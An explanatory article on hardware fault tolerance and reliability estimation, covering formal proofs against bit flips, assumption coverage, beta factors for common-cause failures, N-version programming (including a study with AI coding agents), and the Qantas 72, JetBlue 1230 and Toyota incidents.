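The theorem covers programs that pass the type check and suffer one fault. Such a program either follows its normal path, stops at an illegal address, or calls the recovery routine. If it enters a wrong block of code, it detects the mistake before leaving that block. The theorem doesn't guarantee correct results, since a program on its normal path may still contain wrong values of one colour. It also assumes that a faulty jump lands at the start of a block, although real faults can send a processor into the middle of one.

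Perry and Walker cite an overhead of about 35% for software protection of this general type, whereas duplicating or triplicating hardware adds 100% or 200%. The protection depends on keeping the two copies separate. An ordinary compiler may merge two loads from the same address into one, which is harmless on perfect hardware but lets one flipped bit corrupt both copies.

Chip design tools make the same kind of change. Rogenmoser and colleagues had to stop theirs from removing triplicated circuits that looked redundant. *Triple Modular Redundancy verification* (Beltrame, 2015) presents a method for checking that triplication is still intact in the finished circuit description. Beltrame applied it to a version of LEON2-FT, a fault-tolerant processor, that had shown errors in radiation tests. A proof about the original program or circuit is therefore not enough without a check of what the tools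 produced.

### Which bits matter in a real processor?

Most processors have little built-in redundancy, so engineers need to know which bits are vulnerable. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Single Event Upsets in a RISC-V Core* (Xue and Zwolinski, 2024) examines all 2,008 register bits of Ibex, a small open-source processor core. Xue and Zwolinski added a gate in front of each register that could invert any of its bits. They did not specify which bit would flip or when, so that a model checker, a tool that searches all possible states of a system, would cover every combination.

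To find silent data corruption, the researchers ran a faulty core beside a fault-free one with the same instructions and used the tool to try to prove that various signals always matched. This took about 11 days. For each signal, the tool proved that flipping any of 81 bits could do no harm and found that flipping about 1,500 others could. The remaining 400 or so were still undecided when the search reached its limits. Far fewer bits could cause crashes, which are easier to detect, with at most 100 able to cause any one type.

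Even the count of 81 safe bits depends on the fault model. Of these, 64 belong to two registers that hold memory addresses. The core never uses four of these bits, but the other 60 count as safe only because Xue and Zwolinski assumed that the memory would correct any resulting fault. Error-correcting memory may not detect a request for the wrong word, because that word's code is valid, so many of these 60 bits could be vulnerable in a real chip.

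In simulations, most flips do no harm, which seems to conflict with these results. In the unprotected version of the chip that Rogenmoser and colleagues tested, only 12.28% of flips outside the main memory caused a failure. Besides the difference in designs, the model checker determines whether a flip could matter for any instructions at any moment, while a simulation estimates how often flips matter in one particular program. Calculating a failure rate requires the simulated figure, but only the proof can justify leaving a bit out of the calculation.

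A monitor runs one short program, so a proof about that program could exclude many more bits than a proof about all programs. *A Formal Verification Approach to Safeguard Controller Variables from Single Event Upset* (Ganesha and Chakrabarti, 2025) takes a similar approach to control software, finding the variables whose corruption could violate a safety requirement under the program's actual conditions. It found fewer such variables than conventional analysis suggested, so a compiler can concentrate protection on them.

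Car makers use such results in the ratio metrics of ISO 26262. *Fault Proof* applies formal analysis to a triplicated circuit and its voter. The analysis excludes faults that can't matter, injects the rest, classifies their effects and collects the figures for the metrics. It takes less effort than simulation. *Formal Verification of Fault-Tolerant Hardware Designs* describes a tool that proves that a circuit's protection stops faults from spreading and that the circuit still does its original job. The second proof matters because a badly added safety mechanism can introduce a design bug.

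### Programs and models with probabilities in them

The theorems so far give a yes or no answer for a fixed number of faults, but other methods calculate with probabilities directly. Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard introduced one such method in 2013 with the programming language Rely. The programmer states how reliable a result must be, and hardware engineers supply the probability that each type of operation works correctly. Rely's checker works backwards from the result and multiplies the probabilities for the operations that the result depends on. If a monitor's decision depends on 10,000 operations, each wrong with probability 10^-12, the decision is correct with probability at least 1 − 10^-8.

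This approach, like a constant failure rate, works better for particle strikes than for defective chips. An average error rate of 10^-12 for comparisons is not reassuring if one defective processor always miscompares readings near the limit.

Probabilistic model checking describes a system as a set of states, with a rate for each move between them, and computes the chance of reaching a failed state. Xue and Zwolinski cite its use for wind turbines and for multi-phase missions in which parts can fail from a shared cause. Researchers have also defined fault trees inside theorem provers, so that software can check every step in deriving the system's failure rate from those of its parts. These methods remove mistakes in the arithmetic and in the logic of the tree, but the parts' failure rates still come from measurement or judgement.

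### Assumption coverage

The probability that the faults which actually occur fall inside the fault model is the assumption coverage. David Powell, a French researcher in fault tolerance, introduced the idea in 1992. The matching bound is

P(failure) ≤ P(faults outside the model) + P(failure with faults inside the model)

A correct proof makes the second term zero. It does not affect the first, which becomes the new P(A). The possibility that the proof or the specification is wrong stays in P(W).

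Latronico, Miner and Koopman (2004), in *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees*, show how much the first term can vary. SPIDER is a fault-tolerant computer architecture whose proofs hold up to a maximum number of faults. Across the 12,600 configurations they modelled, the probability of exceeding this maximum during one hour ranged from below 10^-11 to above 10^-3. The proofs therefore cover some configurations that would easily meet aviation's limit of 10^-9 per hour and others that would exceed it by a factor of a million.

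### When more redundancy makes things worse

A designer can raise the coverage by allowing for worse faults, but this takes more hardware. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) compares two assumptions. If faulty computers always stop cleanly, k + 1 computers are enough to tolerate k faults. If faulty computers may do anything, including sending conflicting messages, the system needs 3k + 1. The second assumption is certain to hold for any single computer, but the larger system has more computers that can fail.

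In Powell's example, each computer fails on average once in five years and a mission lasts ten hours. The chance that a given computer fails during the mission is therefore about 2.3 × 10^-4. The table gives approximate chances that the whole system's assumptions fail, calculated from these figures for different values of p, the share of failures that are clean stops:

| Design | Computers | p = 99% | p = 99.99% | p = 99.9999% |
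|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates one clean stop | 2 | 4.6 × 10^-6 | 9.8 × 10^-8 | 5.3 × 10^-8 |
| Tolerates two clean stops | 3 | 6.8 × 10^-6 | 6.8 × 10^-8 | 7.0 × 10^-10 |
| Tolerates one arbitrary fault | 4 | 3.1 × 10^-7 | 3.1 × 10^-7 | 3.1 × 10^-7 |
| Tolerates two arbitrary faults | 7 | 4.2 × 10^-10 | 4.2 × 10^-10 | 4.2 × 10^-10 |

When p is 99%, adding a third computer to the two-computer design makes it worse, because any one unclean failure can defeat the system and three computers are more likely than two to have one. When p is 99.99%, two computers that nearly always stop cleanly when they fail are safer than four that may fail in any way. Powell concludes that a more permissive assumption about failures is more likely to hold but doesn't necessarily give a more dependable system.

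Aviation's limit would allow a failure probability of 10^-8 over the ten hours. Seven computers meet it whatever the value of p, and three meet it if p is above about 99.9985%. Engineers can raise p by building computers that check themselves and stop when they find an error. Powell describes GUARDS, a design for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, which can use four computers if faults can be arbitrary, three if the computers authenticate their messages, or two if they check themselves. Intermediate assumptions are also possible. Rushby modified the clock algorithm to tolerate more faults of milder kinds without tolerating fewer Byzantine ones (*A Formally Verified Algorithm for Clock Synchronization Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, 1994).

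Extra hardware also adds places for particles to strike. The fully protected chip in *Who Checks the Checker?* has 2.7 times as many registers as the unprotected one and 2.7 times the area. The protection is worthwhile because nearly all the additional faults are harmless, but the extra hardware still uses power, wears out and needs repair.

The software that manages redundancy can fail as well. Rushby and von Henke describe a test flight of the AFTI-F16, an experimental fighter with three flight-control computers that ran without synchronised clocks. The computers read the sensors at slightly different moments and reached different decisions, and each marked the others as faulty. The pilot flew home on a single computer, although no hardware had failed.

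### How well can anyone know the coverage?

Engineers usually estimate coverage by injecting faults. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) explains how to combine the results of these experiments with the rate at which faults occur. By the rule of three, showing that p is above 99.9985% with 95% confidence takes about 200,000 injected faults, all of which must end in a clean stop. This is feasible in simulation, since Rogenmoser and colleagues injected 100,000 faults in each of their experiments.

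However, the statistics apply only to faults like the injected ones. An engineer who injects single flipped bits learns nothing about a clock circuit that sends a weak signal, which one computer may read as a 1 and another as a 0. Driscoll warns in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that designers call some failures "not credible" when their real probability is far greater than the requirements allow. If he is right, errors in choosing the fault model may well outweigh the sampling error in any injection experiment, and P(faults outside the model) needs an allowance for faults that nobody listed.

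A system can also have a plan for faults outside its model. Kopetz (2004) recommends a "never-give-up" strategy, which starts when the fault assumptions no longer hold. Some clock protocols have a form of this built in. *Model Checking a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant Self-Stabilizing Protocol for Distributed Clock Synchronization Systems* verifies a simplified model of a protocol for four computers, at most one of them Byzantine. The protocol works from any starting state, so even if a burst of temporary faults disrupted all four clocks, it would synchronize them again within a known time. The theorem doesn't guarantee synchronization during the disruption, so whether this is good enough for a monitor depends on how long the equipment can safely run without one.

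## What happens when redundant channels fail together?

Redundancy protects a system because independent parts seldom fail at the same time. In a common-cause failure, several redundant parts fail from a single cause, such as a power surge that destroys two processors. Even rare common-cause failures can account for nearly all of a redundant system's risk.

### What 5% dependence costs

Suppose the monitor in the running example has two identical processors, either of which can cut the power. Each fails silently at a rate λ of 10^-7 per hour, or 100 FIT. Technicians test and repair both every T = 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

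As in the first section, one processor's probability of failure on demand (pfd) averages λT/2:

10^-7 × 1,000 / 2 = 5 × 10^-5

At a time t after a test, the chance that a given processor is broken is about λt. If the processors fail independently, the chance that both are broken is (λt)². The average of t² from 0 to T is T²/3, so the pair has a pfd of

(λT)² / 3 = (10^-4)² / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^-9

The second processor appears to make the monitor 15,000 times as reliable.

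Now suppose that 5% of each processor's failures have a cause that disables both. This fraction is the beta factor, β. It splits the failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. The shared part acts like a single component that can break the whole monitor, so it contributes βλT/2:

pfd ≈ [(1 − β)λT]² / 3 + βλT / 2 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-9 + 2.5 × 10^-6

The shared term is about 750 times the pfd of an independent pair. The second processor now makes the monitor only 20 times as reliable, a factor of 1/β. Even if only one failure in 15,000 were shared, the pair's pfd would still be double the independent figure.

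Adding more processors would hardly help. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the model assumes a shared cause disables every channel, so the shared term is the same however the channels vote. For the three voting processors in the previous section, tested once a year, independent failures gave 7.7 × 10^-7. A beta factor of 5% adds 2.2 × 10^-5, five times as much as the voter, which had seemed to be the weak point.

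Shared causes also dominate in industrial calculations. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a system that shuts valves when pressure gets too high. Its two processor modules together have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 5.3 × 10^-7, with a beta factor of 2% for hidden failures. Independent failures that happen to coincide contribute less than 1% of that. The system's two valves have a beta factor of 10%, and shared causes contribute about nine tenths of their pfd.

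### What redundant computers share

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause, such as a failed fan, and a coupling factor, the common feature that exposes several parts to it, such as one cabinet. Engineers can make the root cause rarer or remove the coupling. For a pair of computers, the main couplings are these:

| Shared feature | How both computers can fail | Possible defence |
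|---|---|---|
| Power | A surge damages both | Separate supplies |
| Clock | An irregular signal upsets both | Separate clocks |
| Temperature | A failed fan overheats both | Separate cabinets and cooling |
| Manufacturing batch | The same weak part wears out early in both | Chips from different batches |
| Chip design | The same instructions trigger the same bug | Different processors |
| Software | The same input triggers the same bug | Different programs |
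| Maintenance | A technician enters the same wrong limit in both | Different people, at different times |

Some defences create new problems. Separate clocks let redundant computers read a sensor at different moments and disagree, as happened on the AFTI-F16. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) warn in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* that using different equipment may lead to more human errors, because technicians get less practice with each type.

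The timing of tests also matters. A power surge breaks both processors at once, but heat may wear them out weeks apart. If technicians test one processor every 500 hours, alternating between the two, they are more likely to find the first worn-out processor before the second fails. If they also check the other processor whenever they find one broken, a sudden shared failure stays hidden for half as long on average, which halves the 2.5 × 10^-6.

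### Where beta factors come from

Karl Fleming introduced the beta factor for nuclear power in 1974. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, found 20 versions of the model. The model is appealing because it needs only one number besides the failure rate, but that number is hard to find. The nuclear industry has the most data. Since 1994, an international project has collected data on common-cause events from nuclear plants, eventually in nine countries.

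Engineers without such data usually use a checklist in part 6 of IEC 61508. It has 37 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the channels are on separate circuit boards and whether different people maintain them at different times. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a beta factor. It ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic, which includes processors, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. In the worked example, the range for logic gives the pair a pfd between 2.5 × 10^-7 and 2.5 × 10^-6.

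Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, found no information on how the points in the standard were chosen. Rausand and Lundteigen say that many of the questions are ambiguous and that improving one or two answers doesn't change the result.

The checklist also seems to emphasise the wrong things. Govardhan Rao studied 30 common-cause events in the records of Alstom, a train manufacturer. Operational problems such as poor documentation and training caused 63% of them, and design caused 34%. Yet defences against design causes carry 52% of the checklist's weight, and defences against operational causes only 20%. A system with no operational defences can still get a beta factor of 1% for its logic. Thirty events from one company are a small sample, but a low beta factor is hard to justify for a system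 whose technicians regularly make the same mistake on both channels.

Hauge and colleagues looked at about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They recommend beta factors of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and other field equipment. The industry handbook's values were 5% to 7%, and the checklist's maximum is 10%. The study didn't cover processors, which sit in cleaner surroundings, so it doesn't show that 5% is too low for them. Govardhan Rao, by contrast, thinks the checklist often gives values that are too high.

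Even with good records, the estimated share of common-cause failures depends on the counting method. Among 346 level transmitters, Hauge and colleagues found 54 hidden dangerous failures, 13 of which belonged to three common-cause events. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta factor of 24%. Another accepted formula treats each event as a double failure, which gives 6/47, or 13%. The difference comes from a single event that disabled nine transmitters. Neither formula requires the failed transmitters to belong to the same safety system, so both may overstate the chance that one event disables both transmitters in a particular pair.

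For computers, an assessor should probably allow for at least a tenfold error in beta. Such an error changes the pair's pfd by almost the same factor, because the shared term makes up almost all of the pfd.

### Different programs, same mistakes

Beta factors describe hardware failures, but two computers running the same program also share its bugs. One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system votes on their outputs. Its early supporters expected the programs to fail independently. Some argued that each program could then be less reliable, and one suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

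Knight and Leveson tested that expectation in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check radar readings against 15 conditions, many geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

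Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. An error in any of 241 outputs counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, about 127 such inputs would have been expected, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

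Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which earlier researchers had used and corrected.

In their published counts, a program failed on an average of 702 of the million inputs, while a pair failed together on an average of 13. Pairing therefore reduced failures 54-fold, but would have reduced them almost 2,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. Pairs also varied widely. Of the 162 pairs with one program from each university, 126 never failed together, while one pair did so 325 times.

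Students may make different mistakes from professionals, and AI coding agents may make different mistakes from both. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

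Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be enormous if the points are almost in line. Using different programming languages often didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in different languages in which both programs failed, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

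Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs voting together. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program. Cheap AI-written programs remove the main economic objection to N-version programming, but they still share mistakes.

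Formal proof would have caught the error about circles if the specification had defined the right circle. Two programs proved against the same specification would have fewer faults, but most of the remaining faults would come from the specification and affect both programs. A second verified program therefore adds little unless somebody writes its specification separately.

### Why separate teams don't produce independent failures

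Eckhardt and Lee explained mathematically in 1985 why redundant programs can fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so a failure by one program suggests that the input is hard and that another program may fail too.

Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that developers might have written fails on x. If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

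P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two pfds. The second is the amount added by uneven difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then has an average pfd of 10^-3. Multiplying the two averages gives 10^-6, but the true chance that both fail is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 10^-4.

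The worked example with two processors follows the same rule, with the time since the last test in place of difficulty. Squaring one processor's average pfd gives 2.5 × 10^-9. The remaining 0.8 × 10^-9 of the independent pair's pfd is the variance, which arises because both processors are most likely to be broken just before a test.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, A and B, and so may find different inputs hard:

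P(both fail) = pfd of A × pfd of B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independence predicts. If the hard 1% of inputs for method A had no overlap with the hard 1% for method B, the two programs in the example would never fail together. This is a reason to require teams to use different methods instead of just keeping the teams apart. The results of Ron and colleagues suggest that using different programming languages does not make the methods different enough.

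The formula describes averages over programs that teams might have written. It doesn't give the pfd of the pair that a company actually built, and nobody can observe θ directly.

### Dissimilar processors in airliners

Aircraft makers also vary the hardware. Knight and Leveson describe the system that controls the wing slats and flaps on the Airbus A310. Two different programs run on different microprocessors, and the system continuously compares their outputs. If the outputs differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, the system disconnects. Comparison is enough here because the crew can then land safely using backup procedures, but it would not detect both programs making the same error.

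The Boeing 777 uses dissimilar processors more extensively. Each of its three primary flight computers contains three processing lanes built around different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD. A different compiler translates the software for each processor. A design bug in one processor or compiler should affect only one lane in each computer, and the other two can outvote it. But all the lanes use the same source code, so a mistake in that code or its requirements can affect every lane.

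This arrangement complements a formal proof about source code. The proof deals with programming mistakes, which the lanes share, while the different processors protect against errata, the published design bugs found in every copy of a chip. Engineers could compile one verified monitor program for two unrelated processors, but they would need to justify a hardware model and a translation for each. The two processors would still share the specification and probably the sensors, and using different chips would not protect against the failure of a common power supply.

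### How much credit does diversity deserve?

Few people now defend multiplying the pfds of two programs. The disagreement is about what to do instead. Rushby argues that an assessor who can't assume independence has to measure the dependence, which is infeasible if the dependence is small enough to be useful. To show that two channels fail together on at most one demand in a million, a company needs about three million realistic demands without a joint failure, by the rule of three. The same test would establish the pfd of the whole system directly, so knowing that the system has two channels saves no effort.

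Littlewood and Rushby nevertheless consider it unfair to conclude that diversity is useless. They cite the flight-control systems of Airbus aircraft, which had accumulated enormous operating experience with apparently no critical failure where diversity had been used. They accept that this evidence comes only after years of service and even then doesn't easily support a numerical claim about reliability. Knight and Leveson don't reject N-version programming either. They concluded that it may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, and they advised against relying on it in crucial systems until more evidence was available.

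The experiments support giving diversity some credit, but not a precise amount. In the Knight and Leveson data, adding a second program reduced failures 54-fold on average, but for the pair that failed together 325 times, it reduced the better program's failures only threefold. A claimed factor of ten is well below the average but would overstate the benefit for that pair. An assessor who hasn't tested a particular pair together can't tell whether the claim would overstate its benefit too.

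Regulators can avoid choosing a factor by limiting the final claim. British nuclear guidance recommends a limit of 10^-5 for common-cause faults, so two channels with pfds of 10^-3 and 10^-4 would count as 10^-5, not the 10^-7 obtained by multiplying them. The limit is also a judgement, but it prevents assessors from multiplying several probabilities to reach a figure that no evidence supports. The argument for a possibly perfect backup, described earlier, avoids multiplying two pfds but still needs an allowance for causes that defeat both channels.

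## What did the Qantas, JetBlue and Toyota cases show?

Voting, error-correcting memory and redundant channels are supposed to contain a hardware fault before it does damage. In three well-known cases, a fault or suspected fault may have got past such protection. On Qantas Flight 72, investigators traced the aircraft's movement back to wrong data but never found what had corrupted the data. The cause of the JetBlue incident is still uncertain. In the Toyota case, experts showed how a single wrong bit could hold a throttle open, but nobody showed that this had happened in a crash.

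### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. A command lasting less than two seconds caused the drop, which threw nearly everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. Of the 315 people on board, at least 119 were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). A weaker drop followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

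The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which measure quantities such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Each unit sends its measurements to the flight control computers as labelled numbers. Two minutes before the first drop, one unit began sending brief wrong values, or spikes. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another, so that an altitude, for example, could arrive labelled as an angle of attack.

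The unit marked its inertial data as invalid but sent wrong airspeeds and angles of attack as valid. It had built-in tests for almost every problem its makers had anticipated, but none for this one.

The flight control computers had their own defence against false spikes in the data. They compared the angles of attack from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If the value from unit 1 or unit 2 differed greatly from the other two, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, which was long enough to ignore one short spike. But if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers could accept it as real. They then calculated that the nose was dangerously high and pushed it down.

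The other two units worked normally throughout the flight, so the computers had enough correct data to identify the wrong value. Using the middle of the three values would have excluded any single wrong reading, whenever it occurred.

Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992, with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, none of which revealed the problem. The ATSB found that this work had not fully covered the possible effects of frequent spikes from one unit.

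### Was the risk within the limit?

Flight 72 was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had affected an aircraft's flight path, a rate of about 3.6 × 10^-8 per hour. The ATSB thought a worse outcome very unlikely, so it classed the effect as "hazardous" instead of "catastrophic". It found the rate acceptable because the limit for a hazardous failure is 10^-7 per flight hour.

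Because the observed rate is based on only one event, the true rate could be as high as 1.7 × 10^-7 at 95% confidence, which is above the limit. The limit also depends on how the fault is classified. If the ATSB had judged that the same fault could destroy an aircraft, the limit would have been 10^-9, and the observed rate would have been 36 times that limit.

The unit's own failure rate was also low. Units of this type had failed in this way only three times in over 128 million hours of operation, or about 23 FIT, and they met Airbus's specifications for reliability and undetected failures. However, two of the three failures happened in the same unit, once in 2006 and again on Flight 72. The ATSB thought a small number of units probably had a marginal hardware weakness. As with the defective processors in data centres, the fleet average is a poor guide to how reliable a particular unit is.

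The trigger for the failures remains unknown. The affected units worked normally again after being switched off and on, and nobody could determine exactly how the processor had mixed up the labels. The ATSB found that the trigger was unlikely to be a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration or radio interference, including interference from a naval station near Learmonth. It had too little evidence to rule a particle strike in or out.

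A single event upset may not have caused the Flight 72 accident, but some later accounts treat it as the cause. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), for example, cites the 28 million hours as a sign that accidents from such upsets are exceedingly rare.

Airbus could fix the flight control software without knowing the trigger. According to an ATSB safety notice (2011), Airbus first told crews how to switch off a malfunctioning unit. It then removed the 1.2-second hold and added checks that reject a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if its angle-of-attack data is inconsistent or oscillates. The ATSB's stated aim for the new algorithm was that wrong data from any one unit should not affect it. This is a much better requirement than filtering a list of spike patterns, because it covers causes that nobody has identified.

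### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air, when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose account appears on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

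Suspicion fell on the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. The A320 has two. France's air accident investigator, BEA, reports in its notice *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the drop lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. The notice doesn't explain whether the switch caused the drop or was a response to a fault. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* cites a service report that identified ELAC 2 as faulty.

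Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to remove the L104 version of the ELAC's software from certain aircraft before their next flight. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) describes a vulnerability to solar flares in ELAC B computers running L104. Earlier software on the same type of computer was not affected. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, by loading it or replacing the computers, which Airbus expected to take three hours of work per aircraft.

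The recall potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft (Kammel and Philip, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, 2025). Most of the work was finished within days. The US directive applied to 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 had a configuration that might need the change (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2026).

The JetBlue incident was mild, but Airbus warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could, at worst, overload the aircraft's structure. The FAA added that this could prevent continued safe flight and landing, which makes the failure condition catastrophic. The JetBlue fault therefore falls under the 10^-9 limit. The Qantas fault hurt far more people but was judged against a limit 100 times looser.

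### What the investigators have and haven't said

The radiation explanation comes from Airbus (2025), which said in a press release that analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls".

Regulators and investigators have been more cautious. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which made the recall compulsory in Europe, calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor" and doesn't mention radiation. EASA replaced it in July 2026 with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still relies on Airbus's preliminary assessment and still bans L104 on the affected aircraft, but allows approved versions other than L103+.

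The NTSB published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. According to the NTSB, Airbus identified a "concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. Investigators had examined the two computers at Thales in France and sent other parts to their manufacturers. The NTSB gave no probable cause and described the investigation as ongoing.

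### Was there a solar storm?

There was no solar storm on the day of the flight. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, wrote that the aircraft would have been exposed only to normal radiation for its altitude, and they found Airbus's reference to "intense" solar radiation puzzling. Visual Approach (2025), an aviation consultancy, also found nothing unusual in satellite proton measurements from around that date.

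The solar storm described earlier came on 11 November, before the recall, and briefly raised radiation nearly tenfold. Yet ESA's *When the Sun disrupts aviation* quotes a space weather specialist who knew of no reports of major effects on aviation. Visual Approach notes that no ELAC is known to have pitched an aircraft down during the storm, and concludes that a solar flare did not cause the JetBlue incident.

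This is good evidence against a flare on 30 October but weak evidence against a particle strike. Two hours at ten times the normal level expose a fleet to only as many particles as 20 ordinary hours. The affected aircraft flew with L104 for at least four weeks, so most of their exposure came from ordinary cosmic rays. Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, told Astronomy that these rays can occasionally cause the same problems as a solar storm.

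A rough calculation shows that flipped bits must be common. The memory of the small Trikarenos chip, described earlier, would have an upset rate of about 360 FIT at ground level. At cruising altitude the rate would be a few hundred times higher, or roughly one upset per 10,000 hours. If 6,000 aircraft each carried one such chip and flew ten hours a day, the fleet would have about six upsets a day. The ELAC's memory may be larger or smaller, and error correction would repair most of these flips. Still, a particle could have flipped a bit without a solar storm, and the harder question is why this flip had an effect when so many others don't.

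### How could new software make old hardware vulnerable?

Software can't change how often particles hit a chip, but it can change what happens after a hit. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), Dewi Daniels, a software engineer who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added functions that the other channels did not cross-check, and that it had too little protection of its own, such as spare copies of important data. He says this is a guess, since Airbus has released no further details.

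Daniels describes how his team protected the software for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. They identified the critical data and stored three copies of each item, one with every bit inverted. If an upset changed one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the others, and it also counted these corruptions. European regulators had required such protection even though the system already had redundant channels. Industry guidance lists many similar techniques, including repeating calculations, resetting the program and checking memory regularly.

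Earlier software on the same computers was unaffected, which fits his conjecture but also fits other explanations. For example, L104 might have kept an important value in a part of the processor that lacks error correction, or handled the switch between the two ELACs differently. ELAC 2 might also have had a defect, with no particle involved.

Daniels finds it surprising that an upset caused trouble so soon after L104's release. He infers that upsets are fairly common and that most avionics tolerate them. The calculation above supports his inference, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often L104 would have failed.

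If Airbus is right about the vulnerability, the case shows a weakness in the usual division between hardware and software. The ELAC's hardware could have had the same rate of upsets before and after the update, so a table of component failure rates would not have changed. But the update would have changed the fraction of upsets that could move the elevator. An assessor has to estimate that fraction again for each version of the software. The good record of L103+ would have been poor evidence about L104.

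### Toyota: what NASA looked for

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. Many drivers had reported sudden acceleration, and some people suspected the electronics. These cars connect the pedal to the engine electronically rather than by cable. Sensors measure the pedal's position, a processor calculates how far to open the throttle, and a motor moves it. A separate chip monitors the processor.

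The US road safety regulator asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers spent about ten months on this and published their results in 2011. They tested hardware, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference, and examined more than 280,000 lines of code with tools that included model checkers. They found some electrical faults, such as tiny growths of tin that caused short circuits in pedal sensors, but no electronic fault that would explain the reports of large, uncontrolled throttle openings.

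NASA warned in its report that the electronics were too complex to be proved free of errors, and that the lack of proof against them did not show they were safe.

### What the jury heard in *Bookout v. Toyota*

In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry driven by Jean Bookout crashed in Oklahoma, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in October 2013, the main technical witness against Toyota was Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer who had studied the source code in much more detail than any earlier public analysis.

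Barr's explanation concerned tasks, the separate programs that a processor runs in turn. The Camry's operating system used individual bits in memory to record which tasks should run. If one of these bits changed, a task could stop while everything else continued. One large task calculated the throttle angle and ran several of the safety checks, so stopping it could leave the throttle open and disable those checks at the same time. This is a common-cause failure inside a single processor.

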